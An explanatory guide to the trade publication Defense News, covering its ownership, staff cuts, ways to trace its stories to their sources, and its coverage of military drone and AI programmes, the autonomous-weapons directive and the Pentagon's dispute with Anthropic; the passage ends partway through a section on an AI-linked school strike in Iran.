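# Defense News and its reporting on military AI and autonomous systems

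## The publication, its reporters and where its stories come from

Defense News is an American trade publication about weapons buying, military budgets and defense technology. Army Times Publishing Company founded it in 1986 as a weekly newspaper for defense officials, officers and the companies that sell to them. Today it has a website, a printed magazine, newsletters and a weekly television program. Its publisher, now called Sightline Media Group, also puts out Military Times, Army Times, Navy Times, Air Force Times and Marine Corps Times. The company's other titles include Federal Times, for civil servants, and C4ISRNET, which covers military networks, sensors and electronics.

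These titles began with different readers. On its About page, Defense News claims an audience of "top leaders and decision makers" and promises coverage of policy, budgets, new products and industry finance. The service papers write for the rank and file about pay, careers and operations. Over the past decade, Sightline has gradually combined the titles. In 2016, as Defense News reported at the time, it put one executive editor over Defense News, Federal Times and C4ISRNET, then called C4ISR & Networks. Gildea (2020), in *Changes to Defense News, C4ISRNET and Federal Times announced*, set out the company's plan to print Defense News monthly and make C4ISRNET's magazine a section of it. By 2026, Defense News and the Military Times papers shared a staff list, and a drone story on the Defense News site could easily have been written for one of the other titles.

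The only available audience figures come from the publisher, Sightline Media Group, which credits Defense News with 1.4 million unique users, a social media audience of 757,000, a newsletter audience of 280,000 and a print audience of 36,000. These figures appear on an undated page that sells advertising, and it is unclear whether the users are counted by the month or the year. The figures can't be added together, since one person may read the site, the newsletter and the magazine. The figure of 11 million monthly visitors in Sightline Media Group's *Proud to Serve Those Who Serve* sometimes causes confusion. It covers all of the company's brands and is roughly eight times the number of unique users given for Defense News.

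### Owners and staff cuts

Gannett, the newspaper chain, bought Army Times Publishing Company in 1997. When Gannett split in two in 2015, the military titles went with the broadcasting and digital half, named Tegna. In March 2016 Tegna sold them to Regent, a California private equity firm, which still owns them.

Defense News's story on the 2016 sale quoted Sightline's new president calling the purchase "a public trust and a huge responsibility" and mentioned a search for a new editor, but not layoffs. A former editor of the paper, citing unnamed sources, reported on the competing site Breaking Defense that about 15 people were losing their jobs, including the managing editor, the deputy editor, a business reporter and the host of the television programme. Competitors' coverage of Sightline is therefore worth reading alongside that of Defense News, though competitors have their own interests.

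The next round of layoffs came in 2024, within weeks of a union vote. The federal labor board's record of an April union petition, NLRB's *Sightline Media Group* (2024), lists 22 employees in the editorial unit. Staff voted on 3 June to form a union, according to NewsGuild's *Sightline Media Union Wins Election*. David Roza reported the layoffs on 25 July in Air & Space Forces Magazine, under a headline about the "decline" of a news source for airmen. A charge dated 12 July, NLRB's *Sightline Media Group, LLC* (2024), alleges that the company changed terms of employment unilaterally. The docket does not show whether that change was the layoffs.

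By late 2025, Defense News had only one reporter left, and Military Times had two full-time reporters and a videographer, according to their union. *The Vanquishing of Military.com* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review article mainly about another military news site, reported these figures and noted that contractors and freelancers had replaced some of the people laid off. The union was in a long contract fight and had reason to emphasize the losses, and its president, Stephen Losey, was the remaining Defense News reporter. However, Sightline's own staff lists support the union's account, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

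### Who covers drones and AI

The staff list that Air Force Times carried on 2 May 2024 named separate reporters for each title, most of them assigned a subject. A 28 August 2026 copy of Sightline Media Group's *Editorial Contacts* has a single list for Defense News, Military Times and the service papers. The table compares the two lists on the five Defense News beats and the two C4ISRNET technology beats.

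| Beat | May 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | Steve Losey | nobody named |
| Land warfare | Jen Judson | nobody named |
| Naval warfare | Megan Eckstein | Riley Ceder |
| Congress | Bryant Harris | nobody named |
| Pentagon | Noah Robertson | nobody named |
| Space and emerging technology | Courtney Albon | nobody named |
| Networks and IT | Colin Demarest | nobody named |

The later list has 12 other reporters in the United States with no subject beside their names, and no reporter on it has AI or unmanned systems as a title. The 2024 list had no such title either, so this doesn't mean an AI desk closed. Reporters on neighbouring beats used to cover drones and AI. Sightline Media Group announced that Robertson, the Pentagon reporter, was a finalist for a 2024 aerospace media award, in the unmanned category, for a piece on a Pentagon drone programme's troubles with money,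 production and bureaucracy. The publication has since lost most of those neighbouring beats. A reporter who covers the Air Force all year has a fair chance of remembering what the service promised about a drone last spring, which a general reporter has to look up.

Staff lists from the months in between show the order in which the reporters left. An undated list from Sightline Media Group still includes Losey, Judson, Robertson and Albon, but not Eckstein, Harris or Demarest. Of the seven, only Losey is on Sightline's February 2026 list, and none are on its April list. Demarest writes the Future of Defense newsletter at Axios, according to Milken Institute's *Colin Demarest*, and Albon is space editor at Air & Space Forces Magazine. Judson left for Bloomberg in October 2025, CJR reported. Anyone who relied on these reporters in 2023 or 2024 should probably follow them to their new outlets.

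The lists do not show why anyone left. A missing name could equally reflect a layoff, a resignation or a late update. A listed person also may not be filing stories. Vivek Raghuvanshi appears as India correspondent on all five lists, including the one from 2 May 2024. On 6 May, Sightline Media Group was calling for his release, a year after he was arrested in India on an accusation of espionage. The company says it has seen no evidence for the accusation.

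Now that fewer reporters have assigned beats, many different writers cover drones. Cristina Stassis, who is listed as an editor, reported on a fighter pilot controlling a drone in flight (Stassis (2026), *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Michael Scanlon and Michael Peck are among the 12 reporters listed without a subject. Scanlon wrote the July story on the Pentagon's new drone office (Scanlon (2026), *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). Ceder, previously an editorial fellow, became the naval warfare reporter, and naval warfare is the only old beat that still has a named reporter.

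Natalie Oliverio and Daniel Terrill have both written drone stories but appear on none of the lists. Oliverio reported on the use of unmanned systems by US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East (Oliverio (2026), in *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems*). Terrill covered a start-up's rival to a well-known American drone (Terrill (2026), in *Drone maker unveils 'low-cost' alternative to MQ-9 Reaper*). Both stories date from September 2026, a few weeks after the latest list, so the two may have joined since, or they may be freelancers.

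The correspondents in Europe have changed less. Rudy Ruitenberg and Linus Höller are on every list from May 2024 to August 2026, and Höller was still writing about drones in October (Höller, 2026, *Germany to set up first drone regiment next year*). Elisabeth Gosselin-Malo, the third correspondent with a Europe-wide post in 2024, was on the April 2026 list but not the August one.

In November 2026 Sightline added a senior position, making Carla Babb head of content for Defense News and Military Times alongside the editor-in-chief, J.D. Simkins. Babb had been Voice of America's Pentagon correspondent for more than a decade and most recently worked at Newsmax. According to the announcement in Defense News (2026), the newsroom published its ten most-read stories ever within the past year. That may well be true, and it doesn't contradict anything the union said.

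### Unmanned, semi-autonomous, autonomous

All of these reporters use three terms that are easy to confuse. An unmanned system is a vehicle with no person aboard, whether a remote operator steers it the whole way or its own software does. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only targets that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The difference between these two kinds of weapon is who picks the target, regardless of how the machine gets there. News stories also use the same terms to describe flying. Stassis calls the FQ-44, a combat drone that Anduril builds to accompany crewed fighters, "unmanned, semi-autonomous" in a passage where a pilot gives general orders and the drone's software works out the manoeuvres. The phrase links to a story about another drone's first "fully autonomous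 flight". An aircraft can fly itself from take-off to landing and still wait for a human to choose every target. Sometimes the wording is ambiguous. According to the summary of Seck (2026), *Drone carrying M250 machine gun completes firing test*, a quadcopter passed a test that required it to "identify and engage targets", but readers can't tell from that line alone whether software or a remote operator identified them.

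### Tracing a story to its source

A Defense News web address doesn't reliably show where a story came from. In September 2026, the site carried *US Air Force renews efforts to ensure units have accurate spouse contact information* (Kime, 2026), a family-readiness story that Air Force Times originally published. Readers can identify the original publisher in a minute or two with four checks, and a fifth, on the date, helps with older pieces.

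Readers can compare a personal name in the byline with the staff lists, though these are rough. If the byline is a news agency such as Reuters or the Associated Press, the story is wire copy, and the agency should get the credit or blame for it. Checking the byline is useful on subjects such as the AI company Anthropic, where the site runs agency stories.

Coming from a wire service doesn't make a story worse. In October 2026 Defense News and C4ISRNET both ran Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026), with "Reuters" as the only author. The Italian magazine Internazionale had posted the same story about five hours earlier with its full byline, which shows that Rugamer, Marchandon and colleagues (2026) wrote it. Four reporters worked on this one story, while the union had counted only one reporter at Defense News the previous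 November.

A web page's code includes a canonical address, which identifies the story's original location. Readers can find it by opening the code with the "view page source" command in most browsers and searching for "canonical". The F-22 story by Stassis appears on the Defense News site, but its canonical address is at Military Times. The canonical address of Höller's story about the German regiment is at Defense News, so that story is a Defense News original.

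A story's canonical address identifies the Sightline title that filed it, but the writer can be identified only from the byline. The C4ISRNET copy of the Reuters story has a Defense News canonical address because Defense News was the title that filed it, so a reader who skipped the byline would take it for Defense News reporting.

The same code lists the titles that received the story, usually after the word "circulated". Oliverio's story went from Military Times to five other titles, including Defense News. These lists seem to be accurate. The F-22 story was listed for Air Force Times and Defense News but not C4ISRNET, and it is absent from C4ISRNET's *Unmanned Archives* page as it stood the day after publication. The order of the titles is less dependable. The Defense News copy of Scanlon's drone office story puts Military Times, the original publisher, first, while the C4ISRNET copy puts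 C4ISRNET first. The same article on three Sightline sites therefore counts as one source, not as independent confirmation.

The last of the four checks is what kind of text a piece is. The menu of the Defense News site has separate entries for Opinion, Press Releases, Native and Thought Leadership, none of which is news reporting. Opinion pieces can come from outside the newsroom, and the staff lists give an address for submitting them. "Native" is the trade's term for advertising in the form of articles. Thought Leadership covers white papers, webcasts and events, and probably includes sponsored content too, since Sightline Media Group offers "thought leadership opportunities" to its advertising clients. Some of this material appears close to the news. On C4ISRNet's page about unmanned systems, a strip marked "Featured" above the headlines links to two white papers whose web addresses contain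 the names of the companies TRM Labs and Pluralsight. The menu doesn't show whether the advertising affects the reporting.

Labels only partly help readers distinguish press releases from reporting. The announcement of Babb's appointment in Defense News is a press release written by Sightline Media Group, which owns the site. Yet a line at the top warns that it was "written by a 3rd party company" and that the site "cannot confirm accuracy", presumably because the software attaches this warning to every release. The page is also in the News section, so a reader who relied on the section name and missed the warning would take the company's praise of its own hire as reporting.

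An older piece needs all of these checks and the one on the date. An example is a 2017 commentary on killer robots by Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on arms control at the White House under Barack Obama. The byline is a policy expert's, with no agency involved. A reader may well find the piece on C4ISRNET, but its canonical address points to Defense News as the original, so Defense News is the title to cite. As a commentary, it is good evidence of what Wolfsthal thought in 2017 but weak evidence of what any weapon could do. The C4ISRNET copy also has a 2026 modification date, which might suggest that someone had updated the argument.

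A 2017 commentary with a 2026 modification date was very likely not revised in 2026. Sightline moved its sites to new publishing software that year, and the move left new dates on old pages. Military Times' *Privacy Policy* (2021) has a modification date of 8 August 2026 and lists its author as "migration". Sightline Media Group's *Terms of Services* (2021) has the same author and date, with a time 17 minutes later. The C4ISRNET copy of Scanlon's drone office story has a modification time less than five minutes after that, though the Defense News copy had last changed on 2 July, the day it appeared. A 2026 date on the commentary is not evidence of revision unless the text has an editor's note or differs from an older saved copy. A bibliography should list the piece under 2017.

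### A small count

How much of the drone coverage is Defense News's own? The page that collects it, Defense News' *Unmanned Archives*, gives headlines and summaries without bylines, so each story has to be traced separately. On 23 October 2026 the first six stories on the page dated from 14 to 21 October. Three of them have a known origin:

- the story on shooting down drones near power plants and other infrastructure, from Reuters;
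- the F-22 story, from Military Times;
- Terrill (2026), in *Arizona Guard first to field Gray Eagle 25M drone*, also from Military Times.

Of the three stories counted, one is an agency story, two are from a sister title and none are from Defense News. The other three were not counted, and any of them could be a Defense News original. Three stories from one week are too few to support a percentage, and the week was unusual because it overlapped with coverage of the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army, a large trade show.

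Five more drone stories from July to October 2026 mostly fit the same pattern. Those by Scanlon, Oliverio and Seck, and Terrill's piece on the Reaper rival, began at Military Times, while Höller's began at Defense News. These stories aren't a random sample either. Still, of the eight stories with a known origin, six came from Military Times, and the only Defense News original came from Europe, where the correspondents have stayed longest. A reasonable guess is that an American drone story on the site started at Military Times, and that a European one has a better chance of being Defense News's own work. Readers can check this against the story's canonical address.

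## Following drone and AI programmes from announcement to delivery

Besides its Unmanned page, Defense News has a military technology page, MilTech, which carries much of its AI coverage. On 23 October 2026, the latest six stories on Unmanned and the latest seven on MilTech made 12 in total, because the F-22 flight appeared on both. They ranged from AI that would review aerial refuelling through a tanker's cameras to an Army competition for humanoid robots. MilTech also covers other technology, and one of its seven stories was about guidance kits for munitions.

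Officials' remarks were the most common reason for a story, accounting for four of the 12. In one, an Army commander said the timing of a new command-and-control network depended on funds. Two stories reported deals, the Navy's with Gecko Robotics and one with the arms maker BAE Systems for the guidance kits. Two covered announcements, one by the Marine Corps and one by the drone maker General Atomics, and another covered a flight test. The other three were about the humanoid robot competition, the Air Force's wish for refuelling AI and a European policy debate. These counts are rough because they rely on headlines, and another reader might classify a story or two differently.

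Trade shows explain part of the timing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had spoken at the Association of the United States Army's meeting the week before. Sightline's editors added the meeting's name as a tag to both the Gray Eagle story and Seck's story about a drone that fires a machine gun. Terrill's September piece on a cheaper rival to the Reaper is tagged for the Air & Space Forces Association, which runs its own show. A burst of new drones in September and October may therefore reflect the trade show calendar more than any change in what the military is buying.

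None of the 12 headlines reports a drone that a unit had already received. The closest is "Arizona Guard first to field Gray Eagle 25M drone", but the Arizona Guard doesn't have those aircraft yet.

### The stages of a programme

It helps to check how far the programme in each story has got. The table lists the usual stages, though programmes don't always go through them in order. For example, a company may test a drone years before anyone asks Congress to pay for it.

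| Stage | What a number means | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | What an official or company hopes to do | Almost everything |
| Budget request | Money the Pentagon wants from Congress | Congress can cut, raise or refuse it |
| Appropriation | Money Congress has made available by law | The Pentagon may spend it slowly |
| Contract | Money committed, or only a ceiling | Orders may stay far below the ceiling |
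| Test | Results under chosen conditions | Performance under other conditions |
| Delivery | Items that have reached the military | Whether crews, spares and training are ready |
| Use in the field | Users, flights or targets | Whether the use achieved its purpose |

Contract figures probably mislead readers most often, because they look like sales. BAE's framework agreement is for "up to" 25,000 guidance kits a year, so the Pentagon could order far fewer without breaching it. A contract ceiling is likewise the most the Pentagon may spend, and it may have committed much less.

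It matters most who ran a test, because a maker that tests its own drone picks the range, the weather and the targets. The Pentagon has an independent office to check such results, but Hegseth cut it in half in 2025, according to a headline in Army Times. Readers may therefore see fewer independent results to compare with what companies report.

### Replicator and the deadlines after it

Replicator is a good programme to practise on because it began with a rough number and a date. In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon found about $500 million for it in fiscal 2024 and requested about the same amount for 2025.

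The longer deadline passed in August 2025. Press reports around then put deliveries in the hundreds, clearly short of the target of "thousands", even though that target was never exact. The Pentagon had also kept some of the chosen systems secret, so outsiders could not make a full count. It later moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose far larger budget request is discussed below.

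A number in a Replicator story in the Defense News and C4ISRNET archives may refer to drones the Pentagon selected, funded, ordered or received, so the verb beside it matters. Only drones received count towards a promise to field thousands.

Hegseth set a new deadline before Replicator's had passed. According to Army Times, he told the services in a July 2025 memo on drone buying to create active-duty formations by September whose sole purpose was to scale up the use of drones. The deadline applied to forming units, so a service could meet it and still have very few drones.

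The Army's next target specified a number of drones. In December 2025 it announced a $1 billion initiative to buy about 340,000 small drones for combat units over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. Tens of thousands were to arrive in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the Army's figures, but is mainly about the much larger sum in its title.

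### The $50 billion request

Hegseth told the Army trade show on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon wanted roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding for autonomous and robotic systems. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority. He called the money a one-time investment. The story began at Military Times and ran in Defense News, C4ISRNET and five other titles.

The $50 billion was a request, and so was the other large figure in the story. According to Oliverio, the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance:

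- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems;
- $14.4 billion for defenses against them;
- $13.5 billion for contested logistics, meaning supply under attack;
- $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy;
- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel.

The two figures may overlap, so adding them to get more than $100 billion could count some money twice. Oliverio calls the $50 billion "separate" from the budget request, but a few lines later she writes more cautiously that the request "does not establish" that the two are the same money, or that the $50 billion is all for drone purchases. The cautious version is more reliable. The headline's "for mass drone production" is narrower than what Hegseth asked for.

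The name Drone Dominance is also ambiguous. In the same story, it refers to both the $53.6 billion request and the Army's $1 billion initiative. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, lists about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, presumably the same $53.6 billion under another name. The post also totals all drone and counter-drone lines in the request at about $74 billion.

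The same post puts the group's previous funding from Congress at roughly $226 million, so the Pentagon was asking for nearly 240 times as much. Congress had used reconciliation for this purpose before. Major General Steven Marks, the group's director, told senators in March that it was already using "critical reconciliation funding" (Marks, 2026, *Statement on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*). The earlier grant makes a second one easier to imagine, but the Pentagon can spend the $50 billion only if Congress passes a bill that includes it.

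Hegseth also spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" (drones that destroy themselves when they strike) and of millions in later years. The Army had expected only tens of thousands of small drones in 2026. The two statements may be compatible, since Hegseth was speaking for all the services and could have meant the fiscal year that had begun two weeks earlier. Even so, his figure is best quoted as a forecast.

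### Twelve aircraft for Arizona

The Gray Eagle 25M is a new version of a drone the Army has flown for many years. Terrill reports that the Arizona National Guard will receive eight by September 2027 and four more by the end of 2029. These dates come from an announcement by General Atomics, the drone's maker.

The same story covers most of the earlier stages. The 25M first flew in December 2023, the same month the government gave General Atomics a $389 million contract to develop it. The company says Congress has since funded three Guard units and that the Guard wants one in each of its eight infantry divisions. Five divisions therefore have no funding yet. If the schedule holds, Arizona will get its last aircraft six years after the first flight.

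The $389 million contract paid for development and not for Arizona's drones, so dividing it by 12 to get a price of about $32 million per aircraft would be meaningless. The "1 million hours of safe operations" that a company vice president mentioned are the record of the Gray Eagle in general, and older versions must have flown nearly all of them.

### AI software

Software is harder to follow because there is no physical delivery to report. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, under contracts worth up to $200 million each, to help develop what a summary in Army Times calls "AI workflows for key national security missions". The Pentagon could spend much less than the combined $800 million, so it would be wrong to report that it bought that much AI. "Workflows" doesn't identify a product, so a reader who wanted to know what the military received would need later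 stories about particular tools and their users.

The data-analysis company Palantir developed the software for Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled system for analysing battlefield data. In August 2025 the Marine Corps gave dozens of units access to Maven, but only on a network for secret information. In June 2026 the Corps adopted a Maven tool for operational reports, as described in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026). A new licence took effect on 1 October, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that all commands, including the reserves, could now use the system on any network they had permission to use.

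The only user figure in that story predates the licence. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a training summit in August, equal to around 3% of the roughly 170,000 Marines on active duty. Opening the system to every command lets many more people have accounts, but only a later count can show whether they log in. Maven's use in the Iran war is a separate matter from its spread through the Marine Corps.

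DefenseScoop, a competing news site, had covered the same order a day earlier. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that the order applies to the "covered units" in the previous year's guidance and those below them, plus the reserve command. That sounds somewhat narrower than "all commands", although the old list may have covered nearly everyone. Vincent also reported that in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract with Palantir to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. That ceiling isn't the price of the Marines' licence. Vincent asked the Pentagon, Palantir and the Marine Corps about the value of the contract behind the order and got no immediate answer.

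### The Autonomous Warfare Command in two outlets

On 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. Sightline covered the announcement in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). The report began at Military Times and was distributed to the four service papers, but not to Defense News or C4ISRNET. This is odd, because its summary is about a buying system too slow for new technology, a problem Defense News readers work on. Defense News may have run a separate story.

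That day, Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth had set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare the command over the following year. Its leaders were Owen West, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. "Creates" was premature, because the Pentagon still needed legislation from Congress and was aiming for 1 October 2027. Peniston (2026) used the more accurate verb "plans" in Defense One's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, and identified the body as the military's 12th combatant command, one of the top-level commands that direct American forces in a region or for a particular kind of mission.

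The plan had grown since the spring. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) reported that in April Hegseth had promised the House Armed Services Committee only a "sub-unified" command, which would sit beneath an existing combatant command. By June the Senate was pressing for a full combatant command for unmanned systems, according to a summary on DefenseScoop's *defense autonomous working group* page. This pressure may have changed Hegseth's mind, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

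An archive search can easily turn up the wrong organization. *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (April 2026) is an announcement by U.S. Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America and the Caribbean. The new command serves only that region and was already being set up five months before Hegseth's speech.

Defense News did cover part of the story in October, when it carried Oliverio's report of the $50 billion request Hegseth made during a panel on Project Agincourt. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth also said at the panel that each service would set up its own component command within the new organisation. Vincent's two main reports on the command give its leaders and timetable but no funding figure.

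The second of those reports, from December, is the most useful for following the command to delivery. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo that West and Strasiser issued on 30 November. They gave themselves until 4 December to send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics. Talks with Congress about the command's powers were due by 31 December, and the choice of a commander by 7 January. If Congress passes no law, they wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They evidently planned to continue without legislation, using the powers they had.

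The memo also changes the meaning of the main deadline. In September, 1 October 2027 was the target for establishing the command. In the memo, it is the date for "initial operational capability", when a new organisation can do some of its work. A command could exist in law without being able to do much, or start work under borrowed powers before Congress had created it, so a story in October 2027 that the Pentagon had met its deadline would need to specify which one. Until then, the commander's nomination is the easiest step for an outsider to check, because the Senate has to confirm four-star officers and publishes their nominations, though it may publish the name some weeks after the Pentagon sends it to President Trump.

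## Using its coverage of autonomy rules and AI targeting

Most stories about limits on autonomous weapons refer to one Department of Defense rule, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which reporters usually call Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Defense News and its sister titles regularly quote that phrase, which is easy to overinterpret.

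### What the directive requires

Under the requirement, a person doesn't have to approve every shot. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for lawmakers, has pointed out that human judgment here doesn't mean direct human control, according to a trade article in Power Systems Design. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons either, but most of them must pass a review by senior officials before development and another before fielding.

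Officials sometimes describe the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon statement cites the directive to support the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop". "In the loop" normally means that someone approves each attack. But the directive sets out how to approve weapons that can attack without an operator, so it can't also require an operator to approve each attack. If a story relies on an official's account of what the directive guarantees, it's worth checking that account against the directive itself.

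The directive doesn't specify how much judgment is "appropriate". ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants Congress to legislate, complained to the armed services committees that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote. The vagueness is at least partly deliberate. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, American representatives again declined to accept fixed thresholds, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, while several other countries pressed for binding language. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's defenses against incoming missiles need different supervision from a drone hunting for vehicles near a town. But the vagueness also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that a weapon fails to meet the directive's standard.

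### Whether the rule has changed

The Pentagon said its 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged. Its announcement, reprinted by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), gave new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment as the reasons for the update. An archived story that dates the start of American policy on autonomous weapons to January 2023 is therefore off by about ten years.

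That November, C4ISRNET carried the Associated Press story *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023). Bajak expected Replicator, the plan to field thousands of cheap drones, to force decisions about which AI the military could trust in weapons. He reported little dispute among scientists, industry experts and officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years, but he named no one in the sentence making this strong claim. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy pilot whom he quoted soon afterwards, described how limited the Pentagon's AI still was, saying, "There's no AI running around on its own."

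The most useful detail in the story may be that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. The directive requires such a review before deployment, but a reader cannot learn from it whether one has happened.

By 2026 both Congress and the Pentagon wanted changes. Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* covers a Senate hearing at which Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive was designed for. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, what adversaries could do and the lessons of the Iran war. Ernst and Michael may have wanted opposite changes, since an update could tighten or loosen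 the rule. The story quotes two senators and one official, but no companies, researchers or rights groups.

President Trump ordered the update on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to issue it and called for annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

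The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update. A Military Times story of 16 September still cited the 2023 version, which suggests but doesn't prove that no replacement was public by then.

Congress may put part of the directive into law. In June, Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had adopted a provision from Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and that it would block the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. The bill's wording, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human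 responsibility". That looks weaker than a block on removing humans, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets. If the provision survives into the final bill, however, the Pentagon could not drop the "human judgment" phrase on its own authority.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions also came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass review, so the company was asking for a limit that the Pentagon's own rule doesn't contain. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic refused.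 These details come from *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on the small website Bot Mutiny that summarises the later appeals court opinion and links to it.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced on social media that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to foreign adversaries. Defense News ran the Associated Press report, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). The headline doesn't mention that the Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out, an important exception that appears further down in the article. The Iran war began the next day, so the military still having Claude in its systems did not contradict the order.

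Reuters dates the designation to March and DefenseScoop to February. Both are defensible, because Hegseth's post came in February but he made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anyone writing about the court case needs the March date, because the judges were reviewing the formal decision.

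In April, Defense News ran a Reuters story, *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026), about the companies that hoped to benefit. Tyler Sweatt, chief executive of Second Front, told Stone of "a massive increase in demand", and Andrew Markoff, who runs the 19-person start-up Smack Technologies, described officers asking for demonstrations. Both men benefit from appearing sought after, and calls and demonstrations may not lead to contracts. The story is decent evidence of what these firms were telling investors and customers that spring.

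On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), also Reuters copy, reports the result, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion and gives Anthropic's response. It notes that the White House and the Pentagon did not immediately reply to requests for comment. The headline covers only one of two designations. The article also reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the other, made under a different law, after finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company.

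The Reuters story doesn't name the law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It also doesn't give the reasoning of the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, or quote an outside lawyer. These omissions are normal for a short agency report on the day of a judgment, but readers who need the legal detail will have to read the ruling.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support, as Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop. They argued that the security grounds were a pretext and that the ruling would threaten every defense contractor. The court had not decided by 20 November, when the legal site Lawfare published Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed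 rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

News agencies wrote all three stories that Defense News ran on the order, the rivals and the ruling. Sightline's own reporters may also have covered the dispute. Stone's story links to five earlier ones at Military Times, dated from 26 February to 19 March, and a staff reporter could have written any of those. Their bylines would show whether one did.

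### The school in Minab

One of Sightline's own correspondents, Katie Livingstone, did write about AI targeting after an American missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) appeared in Military Times on 24 March and also ran in Defense News. Livingstone covers Ukraine for both titles and wrote the story from Kyiv, which helps explain whom she interviewed.

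Livingstone gives a toll of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, and attributes it to UN and Iranian officials. Other reports give different totals, so any citation of the figure should include that attribution. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. According to a CNN report that Livingstone cites, US Central Command had created the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school.

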